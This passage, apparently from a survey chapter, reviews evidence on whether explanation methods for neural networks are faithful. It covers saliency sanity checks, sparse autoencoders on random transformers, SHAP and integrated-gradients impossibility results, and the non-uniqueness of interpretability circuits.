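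*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also describes a test that randomises the training labels instead of the weights. The experimenters shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. Gradients again changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the prediction. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier, produced pictures much like those from guided backpropagation.

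### Why the two heatmaps may both be right

An explanation method uses the input, the network's architecture and the weights. If replacing the weights doesn't change the explanation, then it depends only on the input and the architecture, so the method would have produced the same heatmap before training. A heatmap that highlights a bird might still be correct, since a good classifier probably does use the bird. But it would look the same if the classifier had learned to rely on the branch under the bird.

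This argument assumes that models with different decisions reason differently, which few people would deny. It doesn't need the disputed converse, that models with the same decisions reason alike. Its more doubtful premise is that a faithful method gives the same explanation only to models that reason alike. An attribution leaves out most of what a model does, so the same attribution can be accurate for different models. Suppose one classifier calls a review positive whenever it contains "great" and another calls any such review negative. They make opposite decisions, yet highlighting "great" is accurate for both.

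The architecture can also make two heatmaps alike for a legitimate reason. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* cites work in which randomly initialised networks, fitted to just one noisy image, removed the noise from it. An explanation that ignores the weights may therefore describe something real about the architecture. According to the paper, such explanations are acceptable only when knowing the architecture is enough, so they cannot be used to find errors in what a network has learned.

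The test's result also depends on the images. If a photograph contains a single object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images that contained both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The trained networks' heatmaps highlighted whichever object determined the label and differed from the random network's. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test. Guided backpropagation's earlier failure is still a reason not to use it on ordinary photographs, but it does not show that training never affects the method's heatmaps.

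### Text classifiers with a random output network

Zafar, Donini and colleagues applied the test to all 16 combinations of four transformers and four datasets in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021). The texts were financial headlines, sentences from film reviews, full IMDB reviews, and biographies labelled with one of 28 professions. Each classifier used a small output network to turn the average of a pretrained encoder's hidden states into a label.

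They compared each trained classifier with an "untrained" version, which had the same encoder but a random output network, and with a second trained version, whose output network had started from different random weights.

Similarity here is the Jaccard similarity between the top quarter of the words under each explanation, which is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. For one sentence about a suspense film, the first trained classifier's top words were "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie". The second's were "heart", "suspense", "at", "yarn" and two fragments of "deftly". The sets share two words out of ten, a similarity of 20%. Two unrelated selections of a quarter of the words would average about 14%.

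These are the averages over the 16 combinations:

| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Gradient explanations of a trained classifier overlapped about as much with those of an untrained classifier as with those of another trained one. The two similarities were within ten points of each other in 14 of the 16 combinations. SHAP did much better, with the two similarities more than ten points apart in all 16.

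The result for gradients is weaker than it looks. The untrained classifier makes very different decisions from the trained one overall, but Zafar and colleagues averaged only over texts that both classifiers had given the same label. Few of the biographies can have qualified, because the untrained classifiers labelled only 1 to 3% of them correctly.

Keeping the encoder also preserved much of the information useful for classification. The untrained BERT classifier labelled only 21% of the film-review sentences correctly. With two labels, reversing all its answers would have made 79% correct. The encoder probably still separated positive from negative sentences, and the random output network reversed the labels. If so, the two classifiers resemble the pair that treat "great" in opposite ways, and similar heatmaps could be accurate for both. Zafar and colleagues left randomising the encoder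 to future work.

A single random draw can also be misleading. In *More Than Words* (2021), an untrained classifier's accuracy on a two-label dataset ranged from 6% to 71% across five random seeds. Reversing the predictions from the worst seed would have given 94% accuracy.

Zafar and colleagues also deleted words in order of their attributed importance until the label changed. For the trained BERT classifier on film-review sentences, they had to delete 22% of the words in SHAP's order and 61% in random order. For the untrained classifier, they had to delete 26% and 49%. They count this as a failure of SHAP, because it beat random attributions on an untrained model.

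Even an untrained classifier computes its label from the words, so a faithful method should find the words that affect that label. The results support the advice to run a deletion test on untrained models too. A good score doesn't show that the classifier has learned anything sensible.

Zafar and colleagues' comparison of two trained classifiers belongs to the other form of counter-example, where explanations differ but decisions match, since the two gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of texts. They call the classifiers almost functionally equivalent and appeal to implementation invariance, but that requirement applies only to networks that agree on every input. Users of two equally accurate classifiers would still see different explanations of the same decision, as with attention in networks trained from different seeds.

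### Readable features in random language models

Many researchers who study large language models explain the model's hidden states instead of scoring the words of a text. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to approximate each hidden state h as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

The directions d₁, d₂, … are called features, and the numbers z₁, z₂, … give their strengths. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any given word. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept, such as economic growth.

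An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers automate the labelling. A language model reads passages where a feature is active and describes the feature. A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other passages. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. Some random versions had the weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with noise of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the word embeddings. As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave a word a new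 random embedding each time it occurred, so the network's input didn't identify the word.

The SAEs on random models scored close to those on trained models in many settings, especially for the larger models, while the control scored near chance. Many features from the random models were active on a single word, such as "trainers", "papers" or "tasks". These features score highly because a language model can easily describe them and predict where they will be active. The random network only has to produce similar hidden states each time the word occurs.

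Some of this structure survives random weights for a simple mathematical reason. Suppose a hidden state is the sum of two concepts, h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wh = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂)

The directions have changed, but the strengths are the same, so an SAE could still recover them. Heap and colleagues found in small artificial examples that random networks with non-linear steps can also preserve such structure or make it more pronounced. They don't claim to have shown that this happens in the Pythia models.

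The spread of a feature's activity over different words did distinguish trained models from random ones. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, while in random models it was generally lower and didn't increase. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different words and still matched their descriptions well.

The SAEs found different features in the trained and random models, with similar average scores. This refutes the claim that a high average score shows that an SAE has found something the model learned, but leaves open whether individual features are faithful. Heap and colleagues say so, and add that an SAE on a random network might be correctly describing that network's simple computation. They first released the work as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and later changed the title to place the fault in the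 metrics.

In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter likewise called the result valid but attributed part of it to the automatic scoring. The commenter was also unsurprised that SAEs might learn features of the data instead of the model. Learning features of the data would be a more serious problem for faithfulness than lenient scoring, because better scoring wouldn't fix it.

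### Tests with random features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) continued this work in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by moving the randomness from the language model to the SAE. They kept the trained language model and restricted what the SAE could learn. One version had random feature directions that stayed fixed during training. A second let the directions move, but they had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A third froze the random weights that determine when each feature is active.

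The restricted SAEs scored close to ordinary ones on several standard tests. Their interpretability score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. When a single feature had to identify a concept such as sentiment, their accuracy was 0.69, compared with 0.72. On a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language Parisians speak, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

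The closest matches often came from the SAEs whose directions could move, which are a lenient baseline because they could still learn a good deal. A direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with any chosen direction orthogonal to that starting point. With completely fixed directions, the editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62, and the SAE explained 58% of the variance in the hidden states, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE. The fixed version matched the ordinary SAE at identifying concepts in one setting, where both had an accuracy of 0.70.

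An experiment with artificial data avoids this difficulty because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated hidden states from 3,200 features, some far more common than others. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four explained 71% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features. They present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

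Other researchers now apply such controls to their own findings. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) uses an SAE to detect changes that further training makes in a model's hidden states. When the experimenters replaced the SAE's 32,768 features with random directions, they detected the changes just as clearly. They concluded that the detection is real but isn't evidence about SAE features, and noted that they had tried only one random set.

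Some methods do distinguish trained models from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for readable features in a model's hidden states without training an SAE. On three models with four to seven billion parameters, its detection score was 0.76 to 0.84 with trained weights and 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights, where 0.5 is chance. Of the 175 concepts tested in each random model, 11 reached the threshold of 0.75 in one model and none did in the other two. The random models probably score above chance because similarities between word embeddings pass through the random layers.

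One can also check whether a feature reappears when the SAE is retrained. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with different random seeds. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The features that almost always reappeared accounted for most of the SAE's ability to reconstruct hidden states and preserve the model's predictions. Those that almost never reappeared were more often tied to spelling, with "substring" in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for the stable features. Reappearance doesn't prove that the language model uses a feature, since an SAE could learn the same property of the data every time, but checking for it does rule out features that depend on a single training run.

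### One model and two inputs

The same form of argument works within a single model. If a classifier gives two texts different labels, the prediction assumption implies that its reasoning about them differs, so their explanations should differ too. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, turned this into a measure called consistency. Take an input x with explanation π, and draw another input x′ at random from all those that also have explanation π. The consistency at x is the probability that the model gives both the same label:

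consistency(x) = Pr(f(x′) = f(x)), given that x′ has explanation π

Here f(x) is the label the model gives to x. The method's overall consistency is its average consistency over inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs in use.

Suppose ten reviews all have the explanation "great", and the classifier calls nine of them positive and one negative. The consistency is 0.9 for each positive review and 0.1 for the negative one, so the average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Someone guessing the classifier's label from the explanation alone would do best to always guess "positive", and would be wrong 10% of the time. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that the inconsistency, here 1 − 0.82 = 0.18, is always at least the error rate of the best guesser and at most twice that rate.

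A counter-example for LIME uses a classifier with two numerical features that outputs 1 if both features have the same sign and 0 if the signs differ. The point (2.5, 0.5) therefore gets 1, and (−2.5, 0.5) gets 0. LIME gives both points the same explanation, with an importance of 0 for the first feature and 0.44 for the second.

LIME arrives at these numbers by fitting a linear formula to the classifier's answers on altered versions of each point:

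1. Near (2.5, 0.5), the first feature is almost always positive. The label is then 1 when the second feature is positive and 0 when it is negative. LIME explains the predicted label, 1, so a larger second feature counts in its favour.
2. Near (−2.5, 0.5), the first feature is almost always negative. The label is then 0 when the second feature is positive and 1 when it is negative. LIME now explains the label 0, and a larger second feature again counts in favour of the prediction.

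The formula fits essentially the same data both times, so the importance is 0.44 in both cases.

The two points differ only in their first feature, so that feature alone accounts for the difference in labels. Yet LIME gives it no importance at either point. A defender can reply that LIME describes only what happens near each point, where small changes to the first feature make no difference. The explanations also match only because they leave out the predicted label. If LIME had explained the label 1 at both points, the second feature's importance would have been positive at the first point and negative at the second. The example therefore refutes the claim that LIME's scores alone determine the decision, but not the claim that they describe the classifier's local behaviour.

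SHAP is perfectly consistent because its scores always add up to the difference between the model's output and a fixed starting value, so two inputs with the same scores must have the same output. But a method that assigned the whole difference to the first word of every text would be just as consistent without being faithful.

Low consistency does not always show that a method is unfaithful, either. Take a linear classifier that predicts "positive" when 2x₁ − x₂ is above zero. Its gradient is (2, −1) at every input, so the gradient has low consistency if both labels are common. Yet it correctly gives the weight of each feature in the classifier's only rule. The labels differ because the inputs differ, while the classifier applies the same rule to all of them. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that a gradient leaves out a constant needed to recover the output. Their measure does not take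 into account that a person reading an explanation usually has the input as well.

Estimating consistency also requires some explanations to occur more than once. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a linear sentiment classifier on film reviews and tested four ways of highlighting words. Highlighting the word with the largest coefficient had an estimated consistency of 0.69. Anchors, a method that searches for words sufficient to fix the prediction, had 0.54, and always highlighting the first word had 0.37. Highlighting the whole text has a true consistency of 1, but its estimate was 0 because no two reviews had the same explanation and the estimate counts an explanation that occurs only once as a failure.

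Dasgupta and colleagues proved that more data may not solve this problem, using two hypothetical methods applied to an infinite set of inputs, half with each label. The first method gives every input its own explanation, so its consistency is 1. The second pairs each input with one that has the opposite label and gives both the same explanation, so its consistency is 0.5. A finite random sample will almost certainly contain no complete pair, so the two methods look identical on it.

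Rounding the scores makes explanations recur more often. When Dasgupta and colleagues rounded SHAP's scores to one decimal place, the estimate for SHAP rose from 0.02 to 0.95 on a dataset of census records but stayed at 0 on a dataset of chess positions. Rounded scores no longer determine the exact output, so the guarantee of perfect consistency doesn't apply to them. A pair of inputs with matching rounded scores and different labels would therefore count against the rounded explanation but not against SHAP itself.

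## How widely such pairs exist: theorems and complete enumeration

Researchers found or built the pairs described so far one at a time. One pair can refute a general claim, but it gives little idea of how common such pairs are. For some attribution methods, theorems rule out one kind of pair or guarantee another kind for almost any input. For very small networks, a computer can list every candidate explanation and count how many pass the usual tests.

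### Two equal networks with different attributions

Sundararajan and colleagues gave two reasons for requiring implementation invariance, which means that networks with equal outputs on every input must receive equal attributions. First, attribution divides the credit for an output among the input features, and this definition does not refer to the network's internal design. Second, networks often have more parameters than they need, so two parameter settings can compute the same function. Training may arrive at either setting depending on where it starts, so any difference between their explanations would reflect an accident of training.

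Gradients and SHAP meet this requirement, but attention weights may not. Integrated gradients also meet it because they average gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) counts SmoothGrad among the invariant methods.

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) do not satisfy implementation invariance. Both methods pass credit back from the output layer by layer. For each unit, they divide the change in its output between the baseline and the actual input by the change in the unit's own input. A gradient instead uses the unit's slope at the actual input.

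Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two small networks built from ReLU units. ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

A(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks differ only in where they subtract 1. This makes no difference if x₁ is at least 1, and if x₁ is smaller, both outputs are 0. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks output 1, and at the baseline (0, 0) both output 0. DeepLIFT nevertheless scores the inputs differently:

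1. In A, the input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, a change of 2, but its output rises only from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT therefore passes back half of each contribution. x₁ contributed 3 to the change and x₂ contributed −1, so their scores are 1.5 and −0.5.
2. In B, the input to the outer ReLU rises from 0 to 1, and so does its output. DeepLIFT passes back the full contributions, which are 2 and −1.

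LRP gives the same scores as DeepLIFT in each network. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks, because both outputs stay at 0 for the first half of the path from the baseline and then rise in the same way.

Slopes obey the chain rule, so multiplying them through a network gives the same result whatever the intermediate steps are. The ratios may not obey it when several inputs feed into one unit, as x₁ and x₂ do here, so the credit each input gets can depend on how the network groups its calculations.

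The guarantee for gradients does not cover networks whose outputs are only nearly equal. Wang and colleagues showed this by adding a second network to BERT.

### What SHAP and integrated gradients cannot reveal

People often read an attribution as an answer to a "what if" question, such as whether a higher credit score would help a rejected loan applicant, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the predicted disease. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a family of methods including SHAP and integrated gradients cannot reliably answer such questions.

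The methods in this family have two properties:

- They are complete, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its average output over a baseline. The baseline may be a single point, as is usual for integrated gradients, or a set of examples, as for SHAP.
- They are linear in the following sense. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

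With only one feature, completeness alone determines the score. Take a feature t with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, and three functions:

- f is 0 up to t = 0.5, and t − 0.5 after that.
- g is t up to t = 0.75, and 1.5 − t after that.
- h is |t − 0.5|.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| g | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
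| h | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

f and g get the same attribution, but raising t slightly above 1 increases f and decreases g. f and h are equal for every t from 0.5 upwards, but one gets an attribution of 0.5 and the other gets 0. The example therefore contains both forms of counter-example, provided that "decisions" means outputs near t = 1. It doesn't violate implementation invariance, because f and h differ below 0.5.

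h also shows that a score of zero does not mean that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues found this inference in work by Liu and colleagues on eligibility rules for cancer trials, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value and that the baseline includes some values outside the range of interest. In the example, the baseline of 0 is far from the values near 1. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour of interest inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do.

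Now suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls", and sees only the attribution. The specificity of the user's test is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true. The sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the least favourable model that fits the hypothesis. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method,

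specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, so no test based on the attribution can offer a better guarantee than guessing.

f and g illustrate the proof. Suppose that a user who sees an attribution of 0.5 rejects "rises" with probability r. This probability is the same for both functions, because the user sees the same number. The user is then right about f with probability 1 − r and right about g with probability r. The specificity is therefore at most 1 − r and the sensitivity at most r, so they add up to at most 1.

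Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a pair exists for any two behaviours a user might want to tell apart. They keep the chosen behaviour near the input and attach a straight line outside that range. Changing the line's slope changes the output at the baseline, and so can set the attribution to any chosen value. For example, one can keep f unchanged from t = 0.75 upwards and replace the rest with a line that runs from −9.5 at t = 0 to f's value of 0.25 at t = 0.75. The attribution becomes 0.5 + 9.5 = 10, although f is unchanged near t = 1. For models with many features, they use functions that depend only on the feature in question, and linearity reduces the problem to one dimension.

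Plain gradients succeed when the task is only to determine whether a very small change in a feature has almost no effect or a clear one. Complete and linear methods cannot guarantee even this. In the table, the slope correctly separates g from f and h. But the change must be small enough for the function to be nearly straight, and how small that is depends on the model. For the function with the added wave 0.001 sin(10,000x), discussed earlier, the gradient is reliable only for changes much smaller than 1/10,000.

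### Whether trained networks behave this way

Specificity and sensitivity depend on the least favourable model, so a method could be right about nearly every network people train and still have no guarantee under the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average performance.

One calculation uses models of the form ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the slope is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average between 0.5 and 1, the attribution is positive only when a is above a threshold of at least 2. The attribution therefore has the wrong sign for every a between 0.5 and that threshold, which covers at least 28% of the models.

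They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five of the datasets were tabular, with data such as credit applications and the chemistry of wines, and three contained images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the outputs. They then measured how well each attribution method could be used to predict whether raising the feature gave a higher output than lowering it, and whether the feature affected the output more than 80% of features did.

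SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros than with each feature set to its minimum, and users could not have known this in advance. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on only some of the tabular tasks.

On images, every method performed close to chance. This is weaker evidence against the methods, because each feature was a single pixel. A small change to one pixel probably has so little effect that the correct answers are close to noise.

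The experiments included no text, and the first assumption fits text poorly because a word is either in a review or not. If the baseline is the same text without the word, and only that word can vary, the word's SHAP value is exactly the effect of deleting it. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the theorem to extend to features with more than a few distinct values, but a word's presence has only two.

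However, a similar counter-example is easy to construct with two words. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a text contains exactly one of the words "great" and "fun", and 0 otherwise. For the text "great fun", adding "great" first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it second lowers the output from 1 to 0. The SHAP value of "great" is the average of 1 and −1, which is 0, and the same is true of "fun". Both words also get a SHAP value of 0 under a classifier that always outputs 0, but deleting "great" changes only the first classifier's output.

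Someone with a precise question can instead change the feature and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether changing the values of ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. This test detects a sensitive model more than 90% of the time and never flags one that isn't sensitive, provided the output cannot change faster than the input. Many attributions take far less computation but lack such a guarantee.

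The theorem refutes the claim that SHAP and integrated gradients scores show how the model responds to changes near the input. It doesn't show that either method miscalculates anything. A score of 0.5 for both f and g is the correct measure of how far each output rose between the baseline and the input.

### Listing every explanation of a small network

Attributions give each feature one score, so different models could plausibly share them. A circuit is more specific because it identifies the components and connections that produce a behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests single out one circuit, and one interpretation of it, for a given network. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate.

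Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A complete explanation of the network has to state which algorithm it uses and where in the network each step takes place. Méloux and colleagues distinguish two ways of searching for such an explanation:

1. In the "where-then-what" strategy, researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the network's answers, then work out what its neurons compute.
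2. In the "what-then-where" strategy, they start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons whose values correspond to its intermediate steps. To test a match, they change a step in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check that the outputs still agree.

The first strategy yielded 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every test input when the rest of the network was removed. Interpreting each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate is also ambiguous. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if any value above 0.5 counts as "true", but AND if only values above 1.5 do. Each choice must also fit the later neurons, which rules out some combinations, but an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit remained, or 45,543 in all.

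The second strategy also failed to single out one explanation. XOR can be written as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and a computer search found 56 such formulas short enough for the network. Méloux and colleagues tested two formulas and found 159 ways to place them in the network that passed every intervention, including some for each formula.

As the two hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but this effect levelled off after about four gates.

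The totals are hard to interpret as counts of truly different explanations. A perfect circuit plus a connection that makes no difference is another perfect circuit, so many of the 85 may be near-duplicates. The two readings of the neuron above also describe the same three values, and each leaves out part of the information. But the search missed candidates too, because Méloux and colleagues didn't count interpretations that spread one gate over several neurons, and they skipped the biggest circuits in the larger networks.

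These results avoid a weakness of the argument from mimic models, which has to assume that two models that make the same decisions also reason the same way. Here, all the explanations describe a single network. If two of them contradict each other, at most one is right, so a test that accepts both cannot establish that either is faithful. The experiment rules out using the tests to establish faithfulness, but one of the accepted explanations may still be correct.

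### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether the lack of a unique explanation is a problem. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the network's behaviour. They cite a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned that some interventions may activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use, and so misrepresent its mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied in part that explanations from such interventions still allow prediction and control. This reply defends the explanations' usefulness, which is separate from their faithfulness.

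Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit is enough to settle on a single explanation, because they see little reason to reject a completely different one just for having one more neuron. A stricter test could require an explanation to account for every state of the network and justify each component it leaves out. Another option is to require explanations to pass several kinds of test.

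A unique explanation may also be impossible. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

Their networks are far smaller than any language model. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they could examine only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. They accept that the problem might disappear in large models but argue that someone would then have to explain why.

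### All subsets of twelve neurons

A language model has too many circuits for any computer to list, but a computer can list every subset of a small group of neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) does this for groups of 12 neurons, each of which has 4,096 subsets, in three models with between one and two billion parameters.

The questions required two steps. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, for example, a model has to get from the tower to France and from France to Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons with a strong effect on the answer. He replaced their values with those they had when the model was asked only for the first step. In 28 of 32 cases the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "France", to the correct one. Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

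Changing the answer rarely required the full group. The smallest subset that changed it had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the answer. Someone who found only one of these subsets could easily have presented it as the mechanism.

Alternatives were more common when the model was less confident in its answer. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 less confident cases but only 4 of the 13 more confident ones. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data and describes this result as exploratory. He also identified the separate subsets from the model's preference between two words, without checking the text it would have generated.

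In another experiment, Yavuz found that a group of neurons can affect an answer without carrying any information specific to the question. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other countries had practically no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question. A circuit that included them would pass the usual test of importance but would not explain why the model answered "Paris".

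### Two circuits with almost no shared connections

Searches over whole language models have to be selective, but they also find alternatives. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used GPT-2 and a standard task, completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Mary". They found one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections, much as the mimic models were trained with a penalty for attending to the same words.

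The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the total. Both produced the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. They share only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those that appear in at least one of the two circuits. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other sets of examples, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

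In 20 searches on the names task, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. Those 11 alone gave the right name more than 90% of the time, and just three of them gave it 86.7% of the time. The circuits therefore work more alike than their small overlap suggests.

Chen and colleagues emphasise that none of the three is indispensable, since removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. But removing any two cut it to about 31%. Removing all three from the circuits they had found lowered those circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%, about the same as guessing. When they excluded all three from the search, they found no circuit above 80% accuracy. They found good circuits without the three only by splitting the task in two according to the order of the names.

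They also proved that, under certain assumptions, several accurate circuits with little overlap must exist. The main assumption is that each connection adds its own amount to the model's preference for an answer. Suppose five connections add 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first and fourth add 5 together, the second and third add 5 together, and the fifth adds 5 alone. A language model has tens of thousands of connections and far more possible subsets, so many subsets have nearly equal totals. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, small differences between the totals don't change the model's answer.

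### Different circuits for the same computation

Two circuits can differ because the search for them went differently, even if the model always does the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a copying task. Given a sequence like "A B C D … A B C", the model must continue with D. The study used separate sets of sequences built from common and rare words, and extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

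The circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and had different connections. These differences don't show that the models copy rare words by a special mechanism, because connections found only with one set of words also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most sets preserved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with words of the same frequency also produced different circuits, so much of the variation came from the search itself.

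To check that their method could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to give a memorised answer when given another. Removing components directly showed that the two tasks used different parts of the network, and the circuits differed in both structure and performance, as expected. On the copying task, the method could still have missed advantages of roughly one to three percentage points, or differences at a finer level than connections between components.

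The result limits what we can conclude from a pair of circuits. If both describe the same computation but include different redundant connections, they don't contradict each other, although neither is the complete mechanism. The difference counts against a circuit only when someone presents it as the only mechanism for the task.

### Several mechanisms within one task

Other tasks do seem to involve more than one mechanism. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) first showed how a standard search could hide this. The researchers scored each circuit by how much of the full model's preference for the right answer it preserved, with 1 for all and 0 for none. Circuit researchers usually call this score faithfulness, but it measures only whether the circuit reproduces the output.

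They took two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box, and extracted circuits from an eight-billion-parameter LLaMA model:

| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits fail on each other's task, so the model appears to handle the tasks differently. The circuit from the mixed examples does well on both. Almost all of its connections come from one or both of the separate circuits, so it probably combines two mechanisms. Someone who believed the examples belonged to a single task could not tell this from the circuit's scores.

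Rai and colleagues then made 136 comparisons between variants of the same task, across three models. The variants differed, for example, in whether the sentence mentioned two or three people, or whether the question was about the first or the eighth object. In 43 comparisons, the circuit for each variant also worked on the other. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. In one model, the circuit for recalling the first object scored 0.93 on that variant but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth.

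The seven cases in which neither circuit worked on the other's variant are the best evidence of separate mechanisms, because when only one circuit works on both variants, its mechanism may include the other's. All seven came from the names and boxes tasks, and none from addition or sequence copying. Rai and colleagues also cite similar earlier findings. Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found three interacting mechanisms for tasks like the boxes task.

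These results matter for counter-examples that rely on the prediction assumption. If a model answers two similar questions correctly by different mechanisms, a faithful method should explain the two answers differently, so the difference between the explanations would be a success of the method.

Describing circuits too coarsely causes the opposite problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads and entire layers of neurons, are largely the same across examples of a task, but also across unrelated tasks. Disabling one task's circuit harmed a second task about as much as disabling the second task's own circuit. Circuits made of single neurons were too specific to individual examples to describe a task in general.

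Rai and colleagues tried to separate mechanisms before looking for circuits by grouping examples according to which connections seemed to matter for each one. In all seven of the clearest cases, the groups largely matched the two variants, although the grouping used no labels. In four of the seven, the circuits from different groups also worked on different variants. In the other 129 comparisons, the circuits from these groups showed no consistently clearer pattern than those from random groups, so the method cannot yet determine how many mechanisms a typical task involves.

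## Written explanations by language models

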